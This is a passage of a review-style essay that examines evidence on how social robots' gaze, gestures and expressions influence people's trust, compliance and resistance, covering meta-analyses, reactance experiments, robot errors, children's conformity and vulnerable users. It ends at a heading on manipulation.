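A narrative review from 2019 covered kinesics, proxemics, haptics, chronemics and combinations of them. The reviewers sorted the effects of robots' cues into four types, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change*, also summarise:

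- *Cognitive framing* is how a person understands the robot or the situation. Someone may decide, for example, that a robot that nods is paying attention.
- *Emotional responses* are changes in what a person feels, such as the better mood that players of the easy imitation game reported with a cheerful NAO.
- *Behavioural responses* are particular actions, such as putting a coin in a robot's collection bucket.
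- *Task performance* is how well a person does something, such as remembering a sequence of arm positions.

A single cue can have several kinds of effect at once. When NAO looked at students during the shell game, they answered faster (a behavioural response) and did worse in the fastest rounds (task performance), possibly because the gaze made them anxious (an emotional response).

The list does not show that cues change what people do by changing how they feel. Suppose ten experiments show that robots can cheer people up, and ten others show that robots can get people to exercise. Together they don't show that anyone exercised because they felt cheerful, since no experimenter measured both mood and exercise in the same people.

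A narrative review is good for mapping a field, but it doesn't produce an average effect, so it can't show how much a robot's posture typically matters.

### Which cues seemed to work

A systematic review published in 2022 examined what makes a social robot persuasive. In August 2019, the reviewers searched three databases for papers with a word beginning "robo" in the title and a term such as "persuasion" or "coaching" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 254 papers and kept 54, which reported 60 studies. They grouped the features that experimenters varied and noted which ones increased compliance.

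Robots usually persuaded people better than leaflets or phones did, but not consistently better than virtual characters or humans. People followed a robot's advice more when the task was difficult. Results were mixed for a robot's character, including its gender and how human it seemed. Robots were generally more persuasive when they used interactive cues such as speech and gaze, and two studies found that verbal and nonverbal cues worked better together than separately. Gestures, however, had only marginal effects, which usually means the effects narrowly missed statistical significance.

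The reviewers also found conflicting results for gaze combined with gestures, though the conflict may be smaller than it appears. They cited one paper in which the two strengthened each other and another in which they did not interact. Both papers come from Jaap Ham's group, concern a storytelling robot, and have nearly the same title, so they may well describe a single experiment. The later paper, the one about NAO and the boy who cried wolf, did report an interaction. Perhaps the reviewers meant that using both cues was not reliably better than using neither.

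Xu, Zhang and colleagues reviewed a narrower field, robots that encourage healthy behaviour. (This Xu, the Xu of the meta-analysis below and the Xu who studied NAO's moods are three different people.) The reviewers searched in August 2023 and October 2024, and found 39 studies. The robot encouraged physical activity in 22 of these and tried to change what people ate or drank in nine. The table shows how often the robots used some of the methods.

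| What the robot did | Studies (of 39) |
|---|---|
| Gave feedback on performance | 23 |
| Gave instructions | 19 |
| Demonstrated the behaviour | 13 |
| Used gestures to support its message | 7 |
| Made eye contact | 5 |
| Moved closer | 4 |
| Used facial expressions | 2 |

Xu, Zhang and colleagues classify some robot cues as "persuasion-enhancing", meaning that they support a message but don't persuade anyone by themselves. For example, one robot gestured towards a glass of water while suggesting a drink, and in two studies a robot proposed a toast. Another robot moved its body rhythmically while a person lifted dumbbells.

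The robots probably moved more than the low numbers suggest. A robot that demonstrates arm exercises is using its body to influence people, even if nobody lists its movements as gestures. The table also shows only which methods designers tried. Xu, Zhang and colleagues did not assess which ones worked, because the studies differed too much in their aims, measures and designs.

The studies also differed in how well they could detect a change in behaviour. Thirteen used sensors, twelve had researchers code videos, and four had someone count exercise repetitions or measure how much water people drank. Twenty asked people about their motivation, often with a single question. One question was worded as if the robot had already had an effect: "How much more motivated are you to change a health behavior?" Eight studies had no comparison group, so people might have behaved the same way without the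 robot.

### Why counting significant results misleads

Counting how many experiments found a significant effect can mislead a reviewer about whether gestures work, even if every experiment was done honestly and competently.

Suppose a robot's gestures increase compliance by 0.4 standard deviations. If one person met the gesturing robot and another met a still one, the first would comply more about 61% of the time. This effect is modest but would be useful to a shop or a charity. If an experimenter tests only 15 people with each robot, a few unusually stubborn people who end up in one group by chance can easily hide the effect. Only about one such experiment in five will produce a statistically significant result.

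If ten teams run this experiment, about two will report that gestures work and eight will report no significant effect. A reviewer who counts these results will probably conclude that the evidence is mixed or that gestures don't work, even though the true effect was the same in all ten laboratories. Running more experiments of the same size makes this mistake more likely, because it becomes more certain that most of the results will be non-significant.

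A meta-analyst would instead average the ten differences. Together, the experiments have 150 people in each group, enough to detect the effect about 93% of the time. A single team would need about 100 people per group for an 80% chance.

Counting results also gives an experiment with 24 people the same weight as one with 640. It treats a result that just reaches significance as the opposite of one that just misses it, although the two may be almost identical. The "marginal" effects of gestures in the 2022 review could therefore reflect either a useful effect that small experiments kept missing or no effect.

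Pooling can also give a wrong answer if some results are missing. With 15 people per group, a difference must be at least 0.75 standard deviations to reach significance, nearly twice the true effect in this example. If journals accepted only the significant experiments, every published estimate would be far too high, and so would their average. Meta-analysts can correct for this *publication bias* only roughly.

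### The average effects of social cues

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, Xu, Chen and You (2023) pooled studies of social cues in two meta-analyses, one on *social presence* (the feeling of being with another social being) and one on trust. For each study, they compared the more humanlike or natural version of a cue with the more machinelike one, such as a human voice with a synthetic voice.

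The reviews reported effects as correlations (*r*), where 0 means no effect. By the usual convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations.

| Cue | Social presence: *r* (studies) | Trust: *r* (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| All cues | 0.17 to 0.18 (25) | 0.14 to 0.17 (44) |
| Face, including gaze | 0.69 (1) | 0.17 to 0.28 (6) |
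| Movement | 0.24 to 0.30 (4) | 0.20 to 0.31 (8) |
| Language | 0.12 (5) | 0.22 (7) |
| Voice | 0.16 (7) | 0.13 (8) |
| Appearance | 0.07 to 0.08 (4) | 0.10 to 0.12 (13) |

Some cells contain a range because some studies reported only that a result was not significant. Xu, Chen and You first counted each of these effects as zero, which probably makes the average too low, and then left them out, which probably makes it too high. Four of the eight studies of movement and trust had this problem. The estimated effect is 0.20 if they are counted as zero and 0.31 if they are left out. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from figures that the experimenters must have had but didn't publish.

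Xu, Chen and You suggest that developers who want a trustworthy robot that people regard as a social actor should prioritize facial expressions, gaze and meaningful movements. The studies don't fully support that advice. The reviewers acknowledge that the large effect of facial cues on social presence comes from one experiment with 24 people. That experiment used a *cobot*, an industrial arm designed to work beside people.

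Three of the four results for movement and social presence also come from cobot experiments, all reported in one paper. These experiments compared, for example, smooth with jerky motion, and an elbow pointing down with one pointing up. The fourth result, from a study of 110 people and a social robot called Alpha, compared gestures with other movements and showed almost no difference (*r* of about 0.03). The confidence interval for the average effect of movement on social presence (the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data) includes zero. Movement may well be important, but these studies are more informative about how industrial arms should move than about whether a humanoid should gesture.

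The results also varied widely around the average for all cues. Individual correlations with social presence ranged from about −0.39 to 0.70. The lowest came from an experiment in which people felt more social presence with plain text than with a character drawn as a stick figure. *I²*, the percentage of variation between results that exceeds what chance would produce, was about 86% for social presence and between 42% and 47% for trust. An average correlation of 0.17 is therefore a poor guide to what a particular cue will do on a particular robot.

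Smaller studies tended to report larger effects on social presence. The average correlation is 0.27 if every study counts equally, but 0.17 if larger studies get more weight. Small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished, or the larger studies may have tested weaker cues. One experiment on a virtual assistant's voice supplied 640 of the 2,498 participants. For trust, the weighted and unweighted averages are almost the same.

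Cues had a stronger effect on trust when the robot was physically present, and a weaker one in samples of university students. If students respond less to these cues than other people do, the many experiments on campuses may underestimate the effect. Samples with more women showed larger effects on trust, but this doesn't establish that women respond more strongly than men, because studies that recruit more women may differ in other ways, such as the task or the robot.

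Xu, Chen and You didn't pool results on people's choices, which is the main limitation for the question of influence. They left out five papers because the researchers had measured behaviour, such as how people divided resources, instead of asking about trust or social presence. They also included chatbots and voice assistants. Their results and those of the 2022 review can therefore both be right, because movement could make people trust a robot a little more without changing their decisions much.

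### Whether the robot has to be in the room

Gestures and gaze are among the reasons to give a robot a physical body. In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) collected studies that compared a robot in the room with a similar robot on a screen or in virtual reality. They found no significant difference in how humanlike the robot seemed, in its social presence or in how engaged people were.

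| Outcome | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | *I²* | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeming humanlike | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.15 | 64% | 11 |
| Social presence | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 | 79% | 9 |
| Engagement | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 | 75% | 9 |

Esterwood and colleagues conclude that virtual robots are a viable alternative for research. That is reasonable for judgements of how humanlike a robot seems, but the other two intervals are too wide to support it. The interval for engagement extends to −0.41, which would be a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, and researchers who replace real robots with videos might lose the effect they wanted to study.

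Bodily reactions give a particular reason for caution. When people saw only an image, they copied an android's expressions less or not at all, and they sweated less or not at all at eye contact with a person. Most of the outcomes that Esterwood and colleagues pooled were ratings, which could stay the same while the body responded differently. They also describe two earlier meta-analyses of humanlike design. In one, the effects of humanlike design did not differ significantly between physical and non-physical robots. In the other, physical robots did better on objective measures but not on people's ratings. Esterwood and colleagues didn't find that pattern for engagement, but only five of their studies had objective measures.

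### Robots and other agents compared with people

The largest of these meta-analyses, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), combined 468 effect sizes from 146 studies. Each study compared people's responses to an artificial partner, such as a robot, chatbot or virtual character, with responses to a human who performed equally well. The table gives some of the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the average responses in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. A negative number means a lower score with the artificial partner.

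| Response | *g* | 95% confidence interval | *I²* | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping or sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 22% | 9 |
| Judging the partner competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 78% | 23 |
| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 88% | 28 |
| Pleasantness of feelings | −0.23 | −0.57 to 0.12 | 86% | 10 |
| Arousal | −0.09 | −0.34 to 0.17 | 47% | 6 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 61% | 18 |
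| Social alignment | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 33% | 22 |

*Social alignment* is the closest of these to persuasion. It includes taking a partner's advice, matching their movements and adjusting one's distance from them. The average difference between human and artificial partners was almost zero, with a narrow interval. In the Bayesian analysis, the data were about 19 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. So people seem to align with artificial partners about as much as with human ones, although they like the artificial ones less and think them less competent.

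This is better evidence of equality than the comparison of physical and virtual robots, but it doesn't show that advice from a machine is exactly as persuasive as advice from a person. Zhou and colleagues pooled advice-taking with other kinds of alignment, and a difference in one could cancel out a difference in another. The result also doesn't show that gestures or gaze contribute anything. A chatbot and a doctor might be equally convincing because they give the same good reasons.

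The clearest difference was in generosity. In games where people could share money with a partner, for instance, they gave less to an artificial partner than to a human one. A robot that asks for something for itself may therefore do worse than a person would, even if people would follow its advice about their own health just as willingly. A charity robot might do better to talk about the people who will receive the money.

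The results for emotion are much less certain. On average, people's feelings were slightly less pleasant with artificial partners, but the interval includes both no difference and a fairly large one. The average for arousal comes from only six studies. Neither figure is good evidence that robots affect people's emotions as much as other people do.

Zhou and colleagues also found that results differed with the study method. In five studies, people read a description of an encounter and imagined how they would respond. They rated the artificial partner much lower than the human on qualities such as empathy and commitment to meeting their needs (*g* = −0.71). In the 12 studies where people interacted with a partner in real time, the ratings did not differ significantly (*g* = 0.08). The two sets of studies also measured somewhat different qualities, which may explain part of the gap. Even so,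 surveys that ask people to imagine a robot are a weak basis for predicting how they will respond when they meet one.

### Weaknesses the reviews share

Combining studies reduces the effects of chance, but it can't repair faults that most of the studies have in common.

The studies that Esterwood and colleagues pooled were small, averaging 63 participants for humanlike appearance, 50 for social presence and 41 for engagement. Splitting 41 people between two versions of a robot leaves about 20 in each group, which is usually too few to detect a modest effect. Experiments that show every participant both versions need fewer people, but their participants are more likely to guess what the experimenter expects and respond accordingly. The studies that Zhou and colleagues analysed were larger, averaging 164 people, though many tested software rather than robots.

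Meta-analysts often check for publication bias, the tendency for studies with weak results to go unpublished, with a *funnel plot*, a graph of each study's effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, so the graph is lopsided if those with weak results are missing. Esterwood and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues found little sign of this, but the check has limited power with nine or eleven studies, which is all that Esterwood and colleagues had for each outcome. Their questions may also be less prone to the problem than questions about gestures. A study that finds people treat a robot just as they treat a person is interesting and therefore easy to publish, while a team that finds nobody responds to its elaborate set of gestures has less to write about.

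In the 2022 review, 64% of the research used tasks with no particular practical application, such as ranking objects after an imaginary crash or making a drink for an alien. Most sessions took place in a laboratory, with a hidden operator controlling the robot. People have little reason to resist advice when the outcome doesn't affect them. When their own money or health is at stake, they may be harder to persuade, or they may listen more carefully. The health studies had more realistic settings, with 20 of the 39 taking place in homes, gyms, schools, clinics and similar places.

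Most people have never spoken to a humanoid robot, so at a first meeting they may watch its hands simply because they are new. The effect of its gestures may then fade with familiarity, or it could grow as people learn what that robot's movements mean. A single-session experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, yet 14 of the 18 laboratory studies and 11 of the 20 field studies in the health review had only one session. The 2022 review included only two long studies, one of six weeks and one of six months.

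Xu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortage of long studies to robots breaking down, sensors becoming unreliable and the intrusiveness of a machine monitoring people for months. Studies of health chatbots, which don't have motors, follow people over time more often. Longer studies also don't necessarily show whether gestures have an effect. One study lasting several months compared cardiac rehabilitation patients who trained with a robot to patients who trained without one. Such a study can show whether the robot as a whole is useful, but not whether its gestures are.

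NAO was the robot in 12 of the 39 health studies. It also appears in 10 of the 39 papers in *Nonverbal Behavior of Service Robots in Social Interactions* (2024), a survey limited to free-to-read papers. Findings about NAO may not apply to larger robots. The reviews also overlap. For example, both the 2022 review and the health review include an experiment in which a robot encouraged children to eat fruit and vegetables. When two reviews agree, it may be partly because they draw on the same evidence.

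Only one of the 60 persuasion studies in the 2022 review recorded bodily signs of emotion. Its experimenters measured heart rate, breathing, blinking and skin conductance to assess stress while people negotiated with a robot. Three of the health studies recorded measures such as heart rate, but riding an exercise bicycle raises the pulse whatever the rider thinks of the robot. Reviewers therefore can't tell from existing studies whether robots that stir people's emotions also change their decisions.

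NAO's popularity could help with several of these problems. If ten laboratories that already own a NAO each tested 30 people with the same script, with the robot gesturing for half of them, they would have the 300 participants in the example above. They could agree on the measurements in advance, record skin conductance as well as choices, and publish every result, significant or not. Testing the same people again a month later would begin to show how much of the effect was due to novelty.

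## When people resist a robot's influence, and who is less able to

If a robot's gestures persuade half of its listeners and annoy the other half, the opposite reactions can cancel out, and a meta-analyst may find an average effect near zero. Psychologists call one form of this annoyance *psychological reactance*, the irritation and resistance people feel when their freedom to choose seems to be under pressure. For example, a teenager who was about to put on a coat may leave it at home because his father ordered him to wear it.

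### How researchers measure reactance

Someone who ignores a robot's advice may feel annoyed, know better or not have listened, so researchers can't infer reactance from behaviour alone. Many use Dillard and Shen's model, in which reactance is a mixture of anger and negative thoughts. For *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), Ghazali, Ham and colleagues asked participants how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated they felt towards a robot. They also asked participants to write down what they had been thinking and label each thought positive, negative or neutral, then counted the negative ones.

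Software also counted angry expressions on participants' faces, but the researchers left these counts out because they fitted poorly with the other two measures. People can be annoyed without showing it, and someone who frowns during a game may just be concentrating. As with mood, the evidence therefore comes mostly from questionnaires.

Forceful wording is well known to trigger reactance, and "you must" tends to annoy people more than "you might". In Roubroeks, Ham and Midden (2010), *The Dominant Robot*, threatening robots caused reactance, especially when their goals conflicted with the person's own. The same team's *When artificial social agents try to persuade people* (2011) describes an online experiment in which people read advice on saving energy when using a washing machine. They felt more reactance when the advice came with a picture or short film of a robot than when they saw only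 the text.

Reactance matters to designers because it calls for a different remedy from confusion. When people ignore a robot's beep, making it louder or having the robot state its request may help those who were confused. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* warns that this is unlikely to help people who understood the request and resented it. A friendlier manner or a reason for the request might work better.

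### A friendly face and a stern one

In Ghazali and colleagues' experiment, 72 adults played a game with a SociBot, the same type of robot that collected donations in Plymouth. They made ten choices to create a drink for an alien. Each choice cost one credit, or two if they asked the robot for help, and a correct choice earned four. They didn't learn which choices were correct until the game ended.

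Half the participants saw the robot with upturned eyebrows and lips, which people tend to trust in human faces. The other half saw it with downturned eyebrows and lips. With both faces, it phrased its advice as orders, such as "Definitely, choose honey!"

| Average result | Upturned features | Downturned features |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for the robot's help (out of 10) | 5.31 | 4.25 |
| Trust in the robot (scale of 1 to 7) | 5.29 | 4.38 |
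| Reactance (anger and negative thoughts combined) | 1.07 | 1.91 |
| Attractiveness compared with a neutral face | +0.53 | −1.69 |

When the orders were identical, participants were 1.46 points angrier, on a five-point scale, with the stern-faced robot than with the friendly-faced one. The number of negative thoughts hardly changed, so the stern face seems to have annoyed people without giving them more objections. The face's effect on requests for help was much less certain (*p* = 0.05).

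People also found the stern robot uglier, as the last row shows. Ghazali and colleagues calculate that liking accounts for the whole effect of the face on trust and reactance, which fits the everyday observation that people put up with bossiness from someone they like. But participants rated both their liking and their anger after the game, so the anger could have lowered the liking instead.

Reactance had almost no correlation with how often people asked for help (*r* = −0.02). Annoyance with a robot may not affect what people do. The game could also have hidden a real effect, because people who asked for help more also heard more orders. If the orders annoyed them and annoyance made them ask less, the two effects could cancel out. Giving everyone the same number of orders and counting how many they followed would avoid this.

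The researchers deliberately made the robot bossy. In an earlier experiment, they had found that forceful language from a robot increased compliance and reduced reactance, the opposite of what Roubroeks's team found with the washing-machine advice. The task may explain the difference. A player guessing which ingredient an alien prefers might be glad of a firm answer, whereas most people already have their own way of doing laundry. Nobody has shown that this is the reason, and the experiment with the two faces can't test it because it didn't include a polite robot for comparison.

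### When more social cues increase resistance

A friendly face may reduce reactance, but *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018), also from Ghazali's group, suggests that more social cues cause more reactance, particularly among people who feel involved in the task. The study compared an agent that wasn't a robot with two versions of a social robot. The simpler version had a humanlike face, spoke and blinked. The other also moved its head, changed its expression and spoke with emotion in its voice.

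*Poker Face Influence* (2018), a similar experiment from the group, compared advice given as text, by a SociBot with few social cues, and by a SociBot with many. The robot with few cues caused the least reactance, which doesn't fit a rule that every added cue makes people more defensive. The result also conflicts with the washing-machine experiment, where text alone caused the least reactance, but that experiment used a picture of a robot on a web page, which is a poor substitute for a robot that talks.

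A possible explanation is that people feel pushed around only by something that seems to have a will. Few people take offence at a printed recipe that says "add two eggs", but the same words sound more like an order from a robot that leans in and raises its eyebrows. If so, the social responses that make a robot engaging would also make it easier to resent. *Emotionally Expressive Robots* mentions a cooperative game in which people trusted and cooperated with an emotional robot less than a neutral one.

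The number of cues probably matters less than what they convey. Head movements may soften an order when paired with a warm expression but make it worse when paired with a glare. The 2018 experiments changed several cues at once, so they don't show whether people were averse to lively robots or to the particular expressions this one made. A researcher could test this by adding the same number of movements to a friendly robot and a stern one, then checking whether reactance falls with the friendly robot and rises with the stern one.

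### Robots in charge

Authority usually helps people persuade others. *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021) tested whether it also helps a robot. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, the study randomly assigned 32 people aged 18 to 41 to meet a Pepper robot in one of two roles. For half, Pepper was the experimenter, and Saunderson wasn't in the room. For the rest, a human was in charge and Pepper was an assistant.

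Pepper persuaded people less when it was in charge. Saunderson and Nejat suggest that participants may not have accepted a robot as a legitimate authority, may have found its behaviour dominant, or may have felt that it threatened their autonomy. Only the last is clearly reactance. Someone who thinks a robot has no business running an experiment, for example, could calmly ignore it.

The aversion seemed particularly strong among men. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* suggests that men may see an authoritative robot as a threat to their status or autonomy. But each role had only about 16 people, so the comparison between men and women is based on very few of either.

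The roles also differed in whether a human was in charge. Participants who met Pepper as an assistant may have followed its suggestions partly to please the human in charge. To isolate the effect of the robot's authority, a study would have to involve a human equally in both conditions. The recommendation that robots act as peers and offer positive incentives is sensible for a shop or gym, but a robot that directs people out of a burning building may need to sound authoritative.

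Another experiment varied the person's status instead of the robot's. The experimenter told 106 people at the start to switch a robot off after a shared task, but when the task ended, the robot asked them not to. A third of them left it on. People who had been the robot's superiors during the task were quicker to refuse its request and slower to agree than people who had worked as its equals. People who expect to give the orders may therefore resist a robot's request more, even when it is polite.

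### Knowing when a robot is selling something

People can also resist influence without irritation because they recognise the attempt. For example, a shopper discounts a salesclerk's praise of an expensive jacket because she knows he may earn a commission. *Persuasion knowledge* is what people know about how others try to influence them, including the awareness that someone is doing so now. In Friestad and Wright's Persuasion Knowledge Model, the shopper combines this knowledge with what she knows about the clerk and about jackets, while the clerk uses what he knows about her.

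*Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* (2025) applies this model to shops. Across five experiments, giving a service robot humanlike features made it seem less sincere when it tried to persuade customers, which affected their attitudes and behaviour. This is probably because a humanlike robot reminds customers of a salesclerk, and they know salesclerks want to make a sale. A vending machine that displays "Try our new flavour!" doesn't prompt the same suspicion, although its owner also wants to make a sale.

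This result limits where the advice in the earlier meta-analysis applies. In that analysis, humanlike cues tended to increase trust. A customer might trust a humanlike robot to tell her where to find socks but not to advise her on whether she needs them.

*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* introduced the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model in 2026. The model applies to agents that generate their own words or movements, and it divides their knowledge into three kinds. *Self-knowledge* covers the agent's role and personality, *user-knowledge* covers the person it is talking to, and *context-knowledge* covers the situation, the topic and persuasive strategies. This knowledge shapes the content of a message and its delivery, including nonverbal behaviour, and both affect the user. For example, a care-home robot that knows about an upcoming event could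 mention it to encourage a resident to attend therapy.

The model implies that designers can make an agent less manipulative by restricting what it knows. It also suggests why people may be poorly prepared for manipulative robots. Most adults have dealt with salespeople for years and know many of their tricks, but have hardly any experience of robots. They may not know whether a robot leans towards them because its designers found that leaning increases sales or just to give its camera a better view. The robot can draw on whatever its language model learned about persuasion in training.

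### Whether awareness protects people from a nonverbal cue

None of these studies directly tests whether awareness removes the effect of nonverbal cues or only the effect of arguments, though there are reasons to expect a difference.

People can examine an argument they are suspicious of. If a robot says that a jacket is waterproof, a shopper can read the label. But a nod gives her nothing similar to check. To correct for its influence, she would have to know that the nod affected her, in which direction and by how much. She may not even suspect that it did, like the students who never mentioned the service table's height. Some bodily reactions may not depend on belief at all, since people's cheek muscles responded to NAO's gaze even when they thought the robot couldn't see them.

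Even so, someone who knows that friendly robots make her spend more can decide never to buy anything on the day she meets one. This works even if she can't tell which gesture influences her and still smiles at the robot. Awareness may therefore help people more when it leads them to set a rule than when it leads them to try to control themselves in the shop.

Awareness of a robot's influence can also make people too cautious. A man who has been warned that a medical robot uses friendly gestures to influence patients might reject its correct advice about his tablets.

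An experiment could separate these effects by giving people the same advice from either a gesturing robot or a still one, and warning half of each group that robots' gestures are designed to influence them. If awareness protects against gestures, the warning should shrink the difference in compliance between the two robots. A similar fall in compliance with both robots wouldn't show this, because the warning might have made people suspicious of anything a robot suggested. Warning a third set of people about the robot's arguments instead would show whether gestures or arguments are easier to resist.

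### When the robot makes mistakes

People also stop following a robot's advice when it turns out to be unreliable. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested whether expressive behaviour helps a robot keep its influence when this happens. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with a Pepper robot controlled by a hidden operator. With half of the men, the robot made eye contact, gestured, nodded and made listening noises such as "uh-huh", while with the rest it kept still.

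In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each man began with a short chat about a topic such as travel or music. He then chose one of three items to help him survive on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. Next, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's opinion and could change his ranking. The first two rounds went smoothly. In the third, Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons and asked the man to repeat himself.

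The researchers measured Pepper's influence by how often the men changed their decisions to match its suggestions. This score fell from 0.25 in the reliable rounds to 0.10 after the errors, according to Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*. Trust also fell, and both declined whether Pepper was expressive or still.

Much of this resistance may have been good judgement. Pepper's errors included giving illogical reasons, and a man who rejected a bad argument for taking the mirror had not necessarily lost trust in the robot. A study in which Pepper chatted badly but then argued well would better test whether awkward behaviour alone damages a robot's influence.

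The errors also came last, so some of the fall could reflect tiredness or boredom with a robot that kept disagreeing. Topoglu and colleagues checked their results with data in which the order varied, and found small effects in the same direction.

Whether expressiveness made the damage worse is less clear than the university's headline suggests. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) write in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that errors damaged trust and influence with both versions of Pepper, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. When the expressive Pepper made mistakes, activity rose in two areas at the front of the brain, one that monitors uncertainty and broken norms and one that people use to work out what others intend. The still Pepper's mistakes didn't produce this pattern.

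The researchers also measured oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding, in the men's saliva. It rose during the errors, and men with higher levels during the expressive robot's errors trusted it less. The researchers interpret the oxytocin as a sign of vigilance rather than affection. In an exploratory analysis, closer coordination between the two brain areas predicted more oxytocin, which predicted less trust, which predicted less influence, but only with the expressive robot. This is one of the few attempts to trace a robot's influence from bodily responses to choices in the same people. But the researchers controlled only Pepper's behavior, not the men's hormones, so the men may have had more oxytocin because they distrusted the robot.

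Mistakes needn't permanently ruin a robot's reputation. In a related experiment over four consecutive days, people who started with an unreliable robot reported more rapport once they switched to a reliable one (Topoglu, 2026, *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*). The bad start may have made ordinary competence seem impressive by contrast.

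### Children and groups of robots

To resist in any of these ways, a person has to notice pressure, suspect a motive or recognise a bad argument, and children have had less practice than adults at each.

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Many participants went along with the group at least some of the time. Vollmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether people show the same *conformity* with groups of robots. Children conformed to the robots, while adults tended to resist, as Sasaki and Inaba (2025) note in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*.

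The children may have thought the robots knew better, or they may have known the right answer and not wanted to stand out. Asking them again in private would help to show which, because only the children who had not wanted to stand out would go back to their own answers.

Robots can influence adults too. Sasaki and Inaba describe two robot versions of Asch's experiment, one in which people conformed significantly and one in which they didn't. They suggest that the social relationship, the quality of the interaction and the experimental set-up affect the result.

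Their own experiment used text chat, with no robot bodies. An AI agent tried to persuade 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. For some of them, a second agent joined the conversation, raised objections and then agreed with the first agent. People's attitudes changed more when they saw the second agent come to agree, and most when they had chatted with it beforehand. Their attitudes changed less if it never agreed.

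A second agent might persuade people partly by avoiding reactance, because nobody is giving them an order and the agent that changes its mind seems to be in their position. Someone who knows how salespeople behave may not be prepared to resist a fellow customer. Two robots in a shop could use the same method, with one nodding along as the other talks, but we can't tell from text chat how much the nodding would add.

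A robot can also affect children's choices with its expression alone. In the pilot study in *Emotionally Expressive Robots*, 22 children in Paris made a necklace with QTrobot, which is 63 centimetres tall and has a screen for a face. A child held up a bead, and the robot expressed happiness or sadness with its face, its body or both. The child then kept the bead or chose another. Each child did this 12 times.

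When the robot looked sad, the children changed the bead in 124 of 132 cases (94%). When it looked happy, they kept it in 117 of 132 (89%). Using both face and body didn't increase the effect. The children's choices matched the robot's reaction 90% of the time with both, and 92% with either one alone. The match rate with one cue was already so high that the experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit from combining them.

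These high percentages don't show that children are especially easy to influence. The children were making the necklace together with the robot, its reactions were the only sign of what it liked, and they lost nothing by choosing a different bead. A considerate adult might have done the same, but the study included no adults. It also had no condition in which the robot stayed neutral, so we don't know how often children would have changed a bead anyway. If anything, older children went along with the robot slightly more often than younger ones, which suggests cooperation more than naivety. A harder test would have the robot look sad about something the child cared about, such as going home.

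### Older, lonely and cognitively impaired people

There is much less evidence on other people who might find robots hard to resist. Participants in the face experiment were 18 to 47 years old, those in the authority experiment were 18 to 41, and the men who met the unreliable Pepper were young. We can't infer from these experiments how an 85-year-old widow would respond to the same robots.

Consoli's team found that older adults did worse than students at recognising NAO's gestures. This could make older adults less open to influence by gesture, because a movement they don't understand can't reassure or encourage them. They could also misread a gesture and act on the mistake. The team measured only recognition, not people's choices, so they didn't test either possibility.

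If lonely people anthropomorphise robots more, as Epley and colleagues propose, they may also give more weight to signs of approval from a robot. A lonely person also has more to lose by seeming to annoy a robot if it is their only visitor. To test this, researchers would need to measure people's loneliness before they meet a robot, then compare how much its gestures change the decisions of lonelier and less lonely people.

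Dementia can make a robot's influence harder to resist, because recognising persuasion depends on memory. Someone who forgets yesterday's sales pitch can't recognise the same pitch today. They may also forget being told that the robot is a machine, or that a company profits when they agree with it. Dementia may affect their irritation less than their suspicion, since a person can feel pushed without remembering earlier pressure. But staff could mistake that irritation for a symptom of dementia rather than a refusal.

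Sex differences are easier to find in these experiments, but neither sex was consistently more vulnerable. Women complied more than men in *Poker Face Influence*, while men reported more trust in the robot in the experiment with the two faces. In the authority experiment, men seemed more resistant only when the robot was in charge.

A person's circumstances may affect their ability to resist a robot's influence as much as age or sex does. A shopper who dislikes a robot's stare can walk away, and the company may lose her business. A care-home resident who can't leave his chair may have to face the robot until somebody moves it. If the robot also brings his meals or calls the nurse, he has a reason to stay on good terms with it even if he disagrees with its advice.

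## When influence becomes manipulation

A care-home resident who exercises because a robot looks cheerful may be walking better within a month, and may still feel used when he learns why it looked so cheerful. People who call an influence *manipulation* are usually criticising how it works on a person, whatever its results. Philosophers disagree about what exactly the fault is, and four of their proposals give different verdicts on three invented robots:

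- A *donation robot* in a railway station turns its head, meets a commuter's eyes and asks for money for a children's hospital. The hospital is real and spends its money well.
- A *care robot* stands up straight, lifts its arms high and moves briskly when it is time for a resident's leg exercises. The exercises will help her, and she knows it.
- A *home robot* lowers its head and lets its arms hang when its owner declines an upgrade costing £8 a month.

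### Bypassing reason

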